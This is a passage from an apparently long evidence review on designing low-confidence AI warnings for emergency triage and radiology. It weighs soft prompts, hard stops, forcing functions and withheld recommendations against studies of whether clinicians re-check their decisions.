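A soft prompt takes little time unless the nurse re-checks the patient. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a threshold of 0.70 produced 120 warnings. Closing them at three seconds each would take six minutes in total, and typing a reason for 20 seconds each time would take 40 minutes. Going back to each of those patients for two minutes would take four hours, so a hospital that wants nurses to re-check has to find the staff time.

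Delaying or withholding the recommendation is also hard to combine with the agreement rule. If the nurse normally sees the AI's level first, the software would have to hide it for every patient with a low score, including those on whom she would have disagreed, because she has not yet chosen a level. If she commits to a level first, the software could hide only the low-confidence matches, but nurses would soon learn that a blank means the AI's level matched theirs.

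Researchers use the term "hard stop" inconsistently, which makes their results harder to compare. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that prescribers must respond to before they can continue. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that block an action completely or require a third party to override them. An alert that requires a typed reason is a hard stop only under the broader definition, which is used here.

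### Alert fatigue

Most evidence on interrupting clinicians comes from prescribing software, which warns about drug interactions, allergies and doses. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

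The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss the relevant ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that clinicians in one intensive care unit overrode some duplicate-order alerts without reading them.

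An 80% override rate would seriously weaken the low-confidence warning. Of the 120 warnings in the example, 46 concerned a wrong level. If nurses dismissed 80% of warnings whether or not the level was wrong, about nine of those 46 patients would get a second look. The earlier calculation that put the break-even point near 70% assumed that nurses would correct 20% of wrong levels. To reach that rate, they would have to find the right level in all nine cases. If they succeeded in half, the correction rate would be 10%.

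But a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are fatigued. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported what share of overrides were inappropriate, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that this share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The same override rate could come from clinicians sensibly dismissing useless alerts or missing dangerous drug combinations.

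Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert, but in one study they cite, the rates varied considerably. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. The clinicians may have misjudged how serious the interactions were. If so, stating the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a large, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

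The override rate would be even harder to interpret for a low-confidence warning. In the example, 74 of the 120 levels that triggered a warning were right, so nurses who re-checked every patient perfectly would still keep 62% of those levels. For those 74 patients, the final level in the log would be the same whether or not the nurse re-checked.

### How far prescribing alerts are a guide

Alerts can change what clinicians do even when clinicians override most of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing. Non-randomised studies reported a benefit more often (50 of 56, or 89%) than randomised trials did (eight of 13, or 62%). Only 12 of the non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes, so the trials are the better guide.

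Better prescribing may not improve patients' health, and only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of those 11 found a benefit. Alerts also seem less reliable when they are intended to end a practice, such as ordering unnecessary tests. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of such alerts.

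*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more often to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that did not. Postponing an alert saved them no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back later. All four studies of passive alerts in Bell and colleagues' review found a benefit, but none was randomised. On this evidence, a message box would probably prompt more re-checks than a number in the corner of the screen, and a "remind me later" button would be a poor addition.

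Prescribing alerts differ from AI warnings in other ways. A drug-interaction alert warns the doctor of a dangerous combination that she may have overlooked, and it suggests an obvious remedy, which is to change one of the drugs. A low-confidence warning gives the nurse neither a new fact nor an alternative level. It also appears with the AI's agreement, so the same box both reassures her and gives her a reason to doubt herself. AI warnings probably cause habituation and lost time as prescribing alerts do, but the success rates of those alerts probably don't apply to AI warnings and may well be too optimistic.

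### Naming what to check

A message that names something to check, instead of only giving the AI's confidence, could remove some of these disadvantages. For the man with discomfort in his upper abdomen, it might read, "Level 2 is the next most likely. Did the discomfort start with exertion? Does he have any pain in the jaw or arm?"

Some medical alerts already work this way. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested a pop-up for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The pop-up listed the patient's current drugs that needed reconsidering, showed the trend in creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and linked to the screen where the clinician could stop the drugs. Each clinician saw it at most once every 24 hours per patient.

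A named check is also easier to verify afterwards. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. They had to pick a reason, and the most common were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283 times) and "will review chart" (188). These two reasons account for 63% of the overrides, but a clinician could select either and then do nothing. A hospital could look for a new blood pressure reading in the record. It would be much harder to establish whether a nurse had taken "a second look", or what a doctor had done after choosing "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review.

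However, a message based only on the model's inputs might have led the nurse to recheck the man's pulse and blood pressure, which were already correct, instead of asking about his jaw. Clinicians would have to write the useful questions in advance for each type of complaint, much as physicians reviewed the symptom list in the orthopaedic system.

Specific questions can also narrow a nurse's attention too far. If the man had no jaw pain and felt no worse on exertion, she might close the box thinking she had done the check and miss a leaking aneurysm. The specific message still seems better, because a busy nurse who gets a vague one will probably just reread the form.

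### Hard stops and delayed care

A hard stop can be very effective at preventing an action. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders* describes a hospital system that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor phoned the laboratory. Doctors called about only 3% of the blocked orders. The hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, though that figure excludes the time doctors spent on the phone.

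The gap between 3% and the 80% override rate for drug-interaction alerts does not measure the advantage of a hard stop, because the two figures come from different decisions. A doctor loses little by giving up a duplicate blood test but may have a good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact. A fair comparison would require testing a dismissible alert and a hard stop on the same decision.

Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an alert that was almost a hard stop, designed to keep doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect. The alert improved prescribing, but it also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it or caused doctors to stop warfarin inadvertently, and the trial ended early. Bell and colleagues do not count these consequences as detrimental to the patients'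 outcomes, but delaying a necessary antibiotic is a risk even when the patient recovers.

At triage, a block would delay the patient in front of the nurse and everyone behind him. Under the agreement rule, the nurse could lift the block by changing level 3 to level 2, which would end the match. If that takes less time than writing a reason, some nurses will change correct levels to wrong ones to get on with their work. The hospital could prevent this by requiring a reason for any change after a warning, but nurses correcting a real mistake would then have to type one too.

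Hard stops may also be tolerable only if they are rare. One study attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to how seldom they appeared, according to the review by Powers and colleagues, as quoted by TechTarget. With 120 warnings per 1,000 patients, a hard stop for each would interrupt nurses for about one patient in eight. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests using confidence bands in general and reserving an "override required" prompt for high-risk edge cases. It is an opinion article and does not test the idea.

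### Cognitive forcing functions

Requiring a reason blocks the decision until the clinician gives one, but it doesn't necessarily make the clinician think. Cognitive forcing functions are steps designed to interrupt a quick, intuitive judgement and make a person reason more carefully. They come from medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, a diagnostic "time-out", and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

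Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with an AI that only explained its suggestions. The designs that reduced it most were often those people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

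The AI systems of 2021 are out of date, but people probably still dislike extra effort. That dislike may be hard to separate from the benefit, because rethinking a decision takes effort. A hospital that judged designs by staff satisfaction could easily choose the one that did least to prevent mistakes. But too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse, so a more annoying design isn't necessarily better.

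*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an early study of these designs with medical students and clinicians in Milan. Each participant diagnoses ten cases adapted from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. For the first five, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and must choose between them. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design. They acknowledge that because everyone sees the single recommendations first, practice on those cases could make the competing diagnoses look more helpful than they are.

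For the man with the aching jaw, this approach would give the nurse one argument for level 3 and another for level 2. The AI would no longer simply agree with her, so she would have less reason to think her choice was confirmed. But it would have to give an argument for a wrong level even when the right one was obvious, and some nurses would believe that argument. The approach would be safer if it were used only when the AI's confidence score was low.

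In *From Confidence to Checking*, Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026) propose a controlled experiment on how explanations and forcing functions affect diagnosis. They focus on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, so even a clear result would not show what happens when the two agree.

### Withholding the recommendation

In selective prediction, the software withholds recommendations that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians cannot copy them or be reassured by them. Developers have usually evaluated it in simulations, which assume that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer decide exactly as they would without AI.

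*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

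1. Every clinician treated three patients without any AI.
2. The researchers then divided the clinicians at random into two groups, and everyone treated six more patients.
3. One group saw the AI's prediction for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to withhold.
4. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean that the AI thought the condition was absent.

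The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when they saw the misleading predictions, and withholding the predictions recovered five of those points. The improvement came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one, so the accuracy figure alone makes withholding look safer than it was.

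One possible explanation they offer is that clinicians, despite the check question, took a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Another is that clinicians concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. A triage model makes only one recommendation, so no other predictions would distract the nurse. But she could still take a blank to mean that nothing was urgent, and under-triage the patient.

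The AI display may not have caused the increase in missed treatments, because the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments then rose by about ten percentage points in both groups, and clinicians who were tired or hurrying to finish a 20-minute survey might have treated less whatever the screen displayed. The results by experience are some evidence against this explanation. With predictions withheld, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, but by only two among those who had. However, these subgroups were exploratory, and the clinicians who had used decision support were also older and more often physicians.

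Comparing the two randomised groups avoids the problem of order, but the paper reports significance tests only against the cases without AI, not for the five-point advantage of withholding the predictions over showing them. That advantage also varied by profession. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than physicians, recovered 13 points of accuracy, while physicians recovered two.

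The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital can do. They withheld 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. Software that relied on a confidence score would be much worse at picking out errors. Even with a well-calibrated model, withholding every prediction scored between 0.50 and 0.70 would mostly hide correct ones. The study was designed to isolate how clinicians react to a deferral, and it does that well. But clinicians missed more treatments even with almost ideal withholding, which suggests that the less accurate withholding available to hospitals would also lead to missed treatments.

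### What the message reveals

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that people's accuracy depends on how much information a deferral message gives them. The researchers asked 198 online participants to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred because its confidence was low. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its answer.

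| | No mention of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer hidden** | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| **AI's answer shown** | About 56% correct | About 59% correct |

(The two figures for the AI's answer shown follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

A low-confidence warning most resembles the bottom-right combination, where people see the AI's answer and learn that the AI is unsure. People in this group did better than those who saw only the answer, but hardly better than those who received no information. Participants were most accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder.

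Showing the AI's answer did more harm than good because the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and its wrong answers had a larger effect than its right ones. Without any mention of deferral, seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, showing the answer would start to help once the AI was right more than 63% of the time (8.7 / 13.8). That is close to the proposed 70% threshold, but it comes from amateurs looking for zebras in photographs and does not establish a threshold for hospitals.

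The experiment tested what the message disclosed and did not compare phrasings, so it doesn't show whether "the model defers to you" works better than "AI confidence is low". Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise, although two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred.

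The two studies had conflicting results on withholding recommendations. The notice improved accuracy for the photographs, but the clinicians who saw a deferral missed more treatments than they had without AI. The hospital study deserves more weight for triage because the people involved and the consequences of a mistake are much more similar, although triage resembles the photograph task in having a single answer for each case.

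### The case for a soft prompt

The best argument for a soft prompt is that it keeps information that is usually right. A confidence score is much worse at identifying wrong recommendations than the researchers were with known diagnoses, so withholding would deprive nurses of a lot of good advice. The prompt can also follow the agreement rule exactly, which withholding cannot do when the AI's level comes first.

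A soft prompt also leaves the decision with the clinician who has examined the patient. She may know why the score is low, for example because the patient has an unusual condition that she has already considered, and she can carry on without entering an explanation. If she ignores the prompt, the patient is no worse off than without it, apart from a few lost seconds, whereas a badly designed hard stop can delay care.

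The case against the soft prompt is that a nurse in a crowded department is likely to click it away. The prompt also arrives after she has made up her mind and seen that the AI agrees, so she has two reasons to think she is right. A hospital might still count the prompt as a safeguard and blame her for clicking it away, even if nobody gave her time to do anything else.

A mixed design would avoid some of these problems. Most low-confidence matches could trigger a soft prompt that names something to check. The software could require an extra step only for the few matches where a shared mistake would be most dangerous, such as a low-confidence level 5 for a patient with chest pain. That step should be a repeat observation or a specific question to the patient rather than a typed reason, which a nurse can enter without leaving her desk.

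## Whether clinicians re-check when confidence is low

Clinicians tend to trust an AI model less when it displays a low confidence score, and they sometimes take longer to decide. No published experiment appears to show that low-confidence warnings make them re-examine the patient or the image more often. The experiment that came closest to testing the proposed warning found no effect on accuracy, but its design made it unlikely to detect one.

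### What counts as a re-check

Re-verification is a further check of the patient or the evidence after the clinician has chosen a category and before that choice is final. To measure it, researchers need acts that an observer or a computer log could record. A triage nurse re-verifies when she repeats a blood pressure reading, reopens the record, asks the patient another question or calls a colleague over, and a radiologist does so when she goes back to the image. Pausing over the warning does not count, because nobody else can tell whether the clinician is reconsidering the case or has been distracted.

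Many studies measure proxies for re-checking, such as decision time, trust in the AI and agreement with it. These may change when clinicians re-check, but they can also change for other reasons. Other studies measure results, meaning how many wrong choices clinicians correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones. Results matter most to patients, but they don't show why a warning failed. If clinicians correct nothing after a warning, the hospital needs to know whether they ignored it or re-checked and found nothing wrong.

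Showing a confidence score can make clinicians agree with an AI less often without making them more accurate. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a triage level with a confidence of 0.60 and is right for 60 of them. A nurse accepts all 100 levels when she cannot see the score but rejects 20 when she can.

| | No score | Score, no re-check | Score, with re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI levels accepted | 100 | 80 | 80 |
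| Right levels rejected | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong levels corrected | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Final levels right | 60 | 52 | 68 |

If she doesn't re-check, she has no new information, so the 20 levels she rejects are the usual mix of 12 right and 8 wrong, and she corrects 4 of the 8 wrong ones. If she does re-check, she rejects 16 wrong levels and 4 right ones, and corrects 12 of the 16. A researcher who measured only agreement would see the same 20-point fall in both cases, although accuracy fell by 8 points without re-checks and rose by 8 with them.

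Decision time is also an imperfect measure of re-checking. In Collab-CXR, the public dataset from the large chest X-ray experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists took longer on average with the AI's estimates than without them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) attributes the extra time to reading the AI's output and entering answers, which radiologists had to do even when they changed nothing.

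Cases with low confidence scores may also be harder for clinicians. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms her team's AI was less certain about. A radiologist could therefore spend longer on a low-confidence case without looking at the score.

Even when clinicians change an answer, the AI may not be the reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2% after seeing the AI's output. No comparison group reread the mammograms without AI, so the second look alone could have caused some of these changes.

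*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that residents working alone diagnosed 87.5% of children correctly. The AI's advice led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of all patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. They therefore corrected about a third of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned less than 2% of their right ones. These figures describe the effect of ordinary AI advice. A study of low-confidence warnings would need to measure how often clinicians corrected wrong diagnoses and abandoned right ones for patients on whom they and the AI had already agreed.

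### A low-confidence alert on chest X-rays

The closest test of low-confidence warnings is *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022), which describes two studies using mock-ups of software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

In the first study, four radiologists and four other physicians talked through 26 X-rays. Every X-ray came with the AI's answer and a confidence between 50% (completely unsure) and 100%. Some also came with an alert, a short phrase describing what was unusual and a coloured box around the relevant information. The box was red for low confidence (53% to 55%) and green for high confidence (97% to 99%). Other alerts marked X-rays that were unlike the training data, or heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the lungs.

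All four non-radiologists wanted the low-confidence alert, but the radiologists were divided. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. An expanded version with a bell curve of the model's confidence helped few of them, and one physician thought it would confuse the average clinician.

The physicians most often described the low-confidence alert as a reason to disregard the AI. One said it made them "just kind of rely on my own skills". That response makes sense when the AI's answer differs from the physician's, but when the answers match, a physician who disregards the AI is left with the same answer and no particular reason to doubt it.

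Two physicians mentioned re-checking, but in response to the high-confidence alert. If they disagreed with a very confident AI, one said they would want a third opinion and the other said they would look for more history and previous images. The proposed warning is instead for cases where the AI's confidence is low and the physician agrees with it. The two physicians were also only describing what they would do, and they were part of a very small group working with mock-ups that contained no patient history to look up.

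The second study measured accuracy. Thirty-three radiologists completed an online survey, which worked like this:

1. The radiologist looked at an X-ray without AI and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far she agreed that it showed an opacity suspicious for pneumonia.
2. She saw the same X-ray with the AI's answer and confidence, plus a heatmap if the answer was "pneumonia", and gave a second rating.
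3. After three training examples, she did this for nine X-rays with an AI assistant that showed alerts and nine with one that did not. The researchers randomised which assistant came first.

Each set of nine included two suggestions with low confidence (51% and 56%) and two with high confidence (96% and 99%). One suggestion in each pair was right and the other wrong. Both assistants displayed the confidence score, so the experiment separated the effect of the alert from that of the score.

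The alerts did not significantly change how far radiologists moved towards the correct answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The reported test statistics imply that most radiologists moved by the same amount with and without the alert when the AI's suggestion was low-confidence. They also did not clearly prefer the assistant with alerts.

Radensky and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The flagged scores were so extreme that the number alone may have been enough to alert radiologists, who could see, for example, that 51% was low on a scale that starts at 50%. The alerts were also shorter than those in the interviews, and perhaps easier to overlook. Finally, the X-rays were probably easy, since the researchers had kept only those on which five experts agreed. Participants' first answers were right for seven of the eight X-rays with very high or low confidence.

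The biggest obstacle to studying errors that radiologists share with the AI is that the X-rays were easy. Each radiologist saw only one wrong low-confidence suggestion with an alert, for 33 readings in all. If radiologists' initial answers were wrong in one of every eight readings, only about four of the 33 involved a shared error. In most of the others, the radiologist had already correctly disagreed with the AI. Four readings are too few to show whether the alert helps people correct shared errors, so the result is only weak evidence against the warning.

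Radensky and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Suresh and colleagues found that showing a model's probabilities when they were low and close together made participants less likely to follow wrong recommendations but did not improve their accuracy. Bussone and colleagues found that describing the AI's confidence as relatively high or low only slightly affected how much healthcare professionals trusted and relied on it.

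### Low scores on breast ultrasound

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that low AI confidence scores changed clinicians' behaviour. The 28 participants, about 60% of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images alone, then ten with the AI's recommendation. In three further rounds of ten, they also saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, and the last two of these rounds also showed the suspected location of the tumour.

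The researchers called a score "low" if the AI's highest probability was below 90%, so many of their low scores would be too high to trigger a warning at 70%. Clinicians got no alert and had to notice the number themselves.

The table compares ratings and times for AI recommendations shown without a score with those for recommendations shown with a low or high score.

| Outcome | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
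|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 3.03 | −0.16 (significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Agreement rating | 3.22 | −0.19 (significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Decision time | 0.26 | +0.13 (significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Trust and agreement fell by less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Decision time rose by about half, although the paper does not give the unit of time and calls the increase small. Some of the increase may have come from the software, which required clinicians who rated their agreement below 3 to enter their own diagnosis in a pop-up window.

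Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy did not change significantly with low scores and fell slightly with high ones, and they attribute the drop to over-reliance. But the numbers look wrong. The estimated change was −8.7 percentage points for low scores, with a p-value of 0.675, and −1.5 points for high scores, with a p-value of 0.020. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) For both results to be right, the margin of error for low scores would have to be about 30 times the margin for high scores, even though both come from the same analysis of the same clinicians.

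Swapping the two p-values makes the margins of error almost identical, so a misprint seems likely. If the p-values were swapped, accuracy fell significantly when scores were low. If the two estimates were swapped instead, the 8.7-point fall occurred when scores were high. Either way, clinicians were no more accurate when they saw a low score.

The experiment cannot show that the low confidence scores caused any of these changes. The images that received low scores were probably harder, and everyone completed the rounds in the same order. The clinicians also gave no diagnosis of their own before seeing the AI's, so nobody can tell which recommendations matched what the clinicians already thought.

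By contrast, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* found that nine physicians had more trust in an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal MRI scans when they were given information about the AI's uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without it). They also finished assessing the outlines sooner (38.6 seconds, compared with 45.2).

The two studies may not conflict. Rezaeian and colleagues compared low scores with no scores, whereas the spinal study compared having uncertainty information with not having it, whatever the level of uncertainty. The physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful parts of each outline, or felt reassured and checked less, either of which would shorten review time.

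### Scores and explanations on chest X-rays

After his mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the AI's confidence as a safeguard. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, tested whether displaying it helped radiologists find lung nodules and masses. Ten radiologists read 140 chest X-rays without AI and with three versions of its output: text alone, text with a confidence score, and text with a score and markings on the image. Of the three, only text alone significantly improved their detection.

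Radiologists had only 25 seconds per X-ray, which may have been too little time to use the extra information. The software also displayed a score only when it reported a finding, so the score could not have helped when the radiologist and the AI both missed a nodule, which is the kind of error the warning is meant to catch.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a larger experiment from 2024, in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Its confidence was either 65% to 79% or 80% to 94%. The AI explained its advice with a box around the abnormality or with similar images from earlier patients. At the lower confidence level, the boxes were less precise and the comparison images less typical.

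| AI's advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box. These results compare types of explanation, so they do not show whether physicians were more careful when confidence was lower. A difference between the two confidence levels would also have been hard to interpret, because the explanations changed with the confidence. The lower band includes values above and below 70%, so only some of its cases would trigger the proposed warning.

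### When a low score means "probably healthy"

The largest dataset on this subject, Collab-CXR, is easy to misread. Patel used it in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* to study when radiologists recommend treatment or follow-up. Of the 493,710 evaluations analyzed, 40,285 led to such a recommendation.

Patel split the AI's "confidence" at the median. When confidence was below the median, radiologists who saw the AI's estimate were slightly less likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than those who saw only the patient's history (odds ratio 0.92, where 1 means no difference). When it was above the median, radiologists who saw the estimate were much more likely to do so (odds ratio 1.66).

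The AI in this dataset gave the probability that each abnormality was present, and Patel's "confidence" seems to be that probability. If so, in many of the cases below the median, the AI gave the abnormality a very low probability of being present. That would explain why the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 15.7 times as high above the median as below it. The small fall in recommendations would then be a reasonable response to those low probabilities, rather than a sign that radiologists hesitated to act when the AI was uncertain.

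A recommendation for follow-up concerns what happens to the patient after the reading, so it is not a re-check. Much of the dataset also cannot show whether a radiologist had already agreed with the AI. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 radiologists in one of the dataset's three experimental designs each read 60 different X-rays, 15 under each of four conditions, so none of them read the same X-ray both with and without the AI.

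The harm that Agarwal and colleagues found when the AI was uncertain is more relevant. It occurred even though radiologists could see that the estimate was close to 50%. If they did look at the X-ray more carefully, that was not enough to offset the harm.

### Language-model advice on 100 cases

In a 2026 study led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, ten readers used advice from language models on 100 chest imaging cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the images themselves.

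Higher model confidence was associated with better use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), which broadly means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. This does not show that readers paid attention to the confidence. Suppose a model is right in 80% of the cases where it is confident and 40% of the others. A reader who accepts every suggestion without looking at the score would use the advice well at those same rates, which gives an odds ratio of 6.

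Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), while better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept them (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a chest wall tumour as synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, three of five readers were wrong at first, and all five were right after they saw the model's diagnosis.

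A fluent rationale may lead readers to believe a suggestion despite a low-confidence warning beside it. The study did not test that combination, and its published results cover which suggestions readers accepted but not whether they looked at the images again.

### Tracking where clinicians look

Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring re-checking because it records where clinicians look before they decide. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors treated a mannequin with sepsis in a simulation suite. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, and could then change their own.

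Doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe (962 looks on average, compared with 704 for safe recommendations). Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself, not to the explanations beside it. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how often doctors looked and how far they moved towards the AI's dose, though 19 doctors are too few to rule one out. Doctors may also check an alarming recommendation closely without re-checking the patient.

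Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured checking more directly in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of the 24 X-rays. Half of the participants could open an "evidence card" that named a region of the image and the signs to look for there. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

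When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often (8.5 times per X-ray, compared with 6.0). They also looked at the image slightly longer (5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3). The researchers recorded a check whenever a participant zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card. The next table shows what happened when the advice was wrong. The middle two rows are calculated from the shares that Han and colleagues report.

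| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and rejected the advice | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Checked and accepted it | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected it without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Accepted it without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |

Recorded checks rose from about 29% of these readings to 38% with the card. But opening the card counted as a check, and only one group had a card, so participants may not have examined the image more often. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2% without it, but Han and colleagues do not treat that difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

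Even after checking, participants accepted the wrong advice in a third or more of cases. If nurses' re-checks succeeded about 60% of the time, as in the group without a card, nurses would have to re-check after one warning in three to reach the 20% correction rate in the earlier threshold calculation. Triage would probably be harder, since a nurse who rejects a wrong level still has to choose among four others.

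The card results support naming something specific to check, but they do not show that a low-confidence message would have the same effect. Even without a card, participants looked back at the image more often when the advice was wrong, perhaps because the image seemed to contradict the advice. A nurse who has made the same mistake as the AI would see no contradiction, and so may have less reason to look back.

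### Comparing the evidence

| Study | What differed | Had clinicians already agreed with the AI? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radensky and colleagues, second study | An alert, with the score always visible | Some had, but the results do not separate them | Movement towards the right answer, preference |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | A displayed score, without a warning | No first answer | Trust, agreement, time, accuracy |
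| *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* | Uncertainty information, without a warning | Physicians rated the AI's outlines | Trust, perceived quality, time |
| Tang and colleagues | A displayed score, without a warning | Unaided readings took place separately | Detection, preference |
| RSNA | Confidence level and explanation together | Advice came with the X-ray | Accuracy, time, speed of accepting or rejecting advice |
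| Patel | Access to the AI's estimates | Not analysed | Treatment and follow-up recommendations |
| AuntMinnie | Model and input, with confidence only observed | Some readers had, but the results do not separate them | Use of right and wrong advice |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Safe or unsafe advice, without a score | Doctors chose doses first | Gaze, change of dose |
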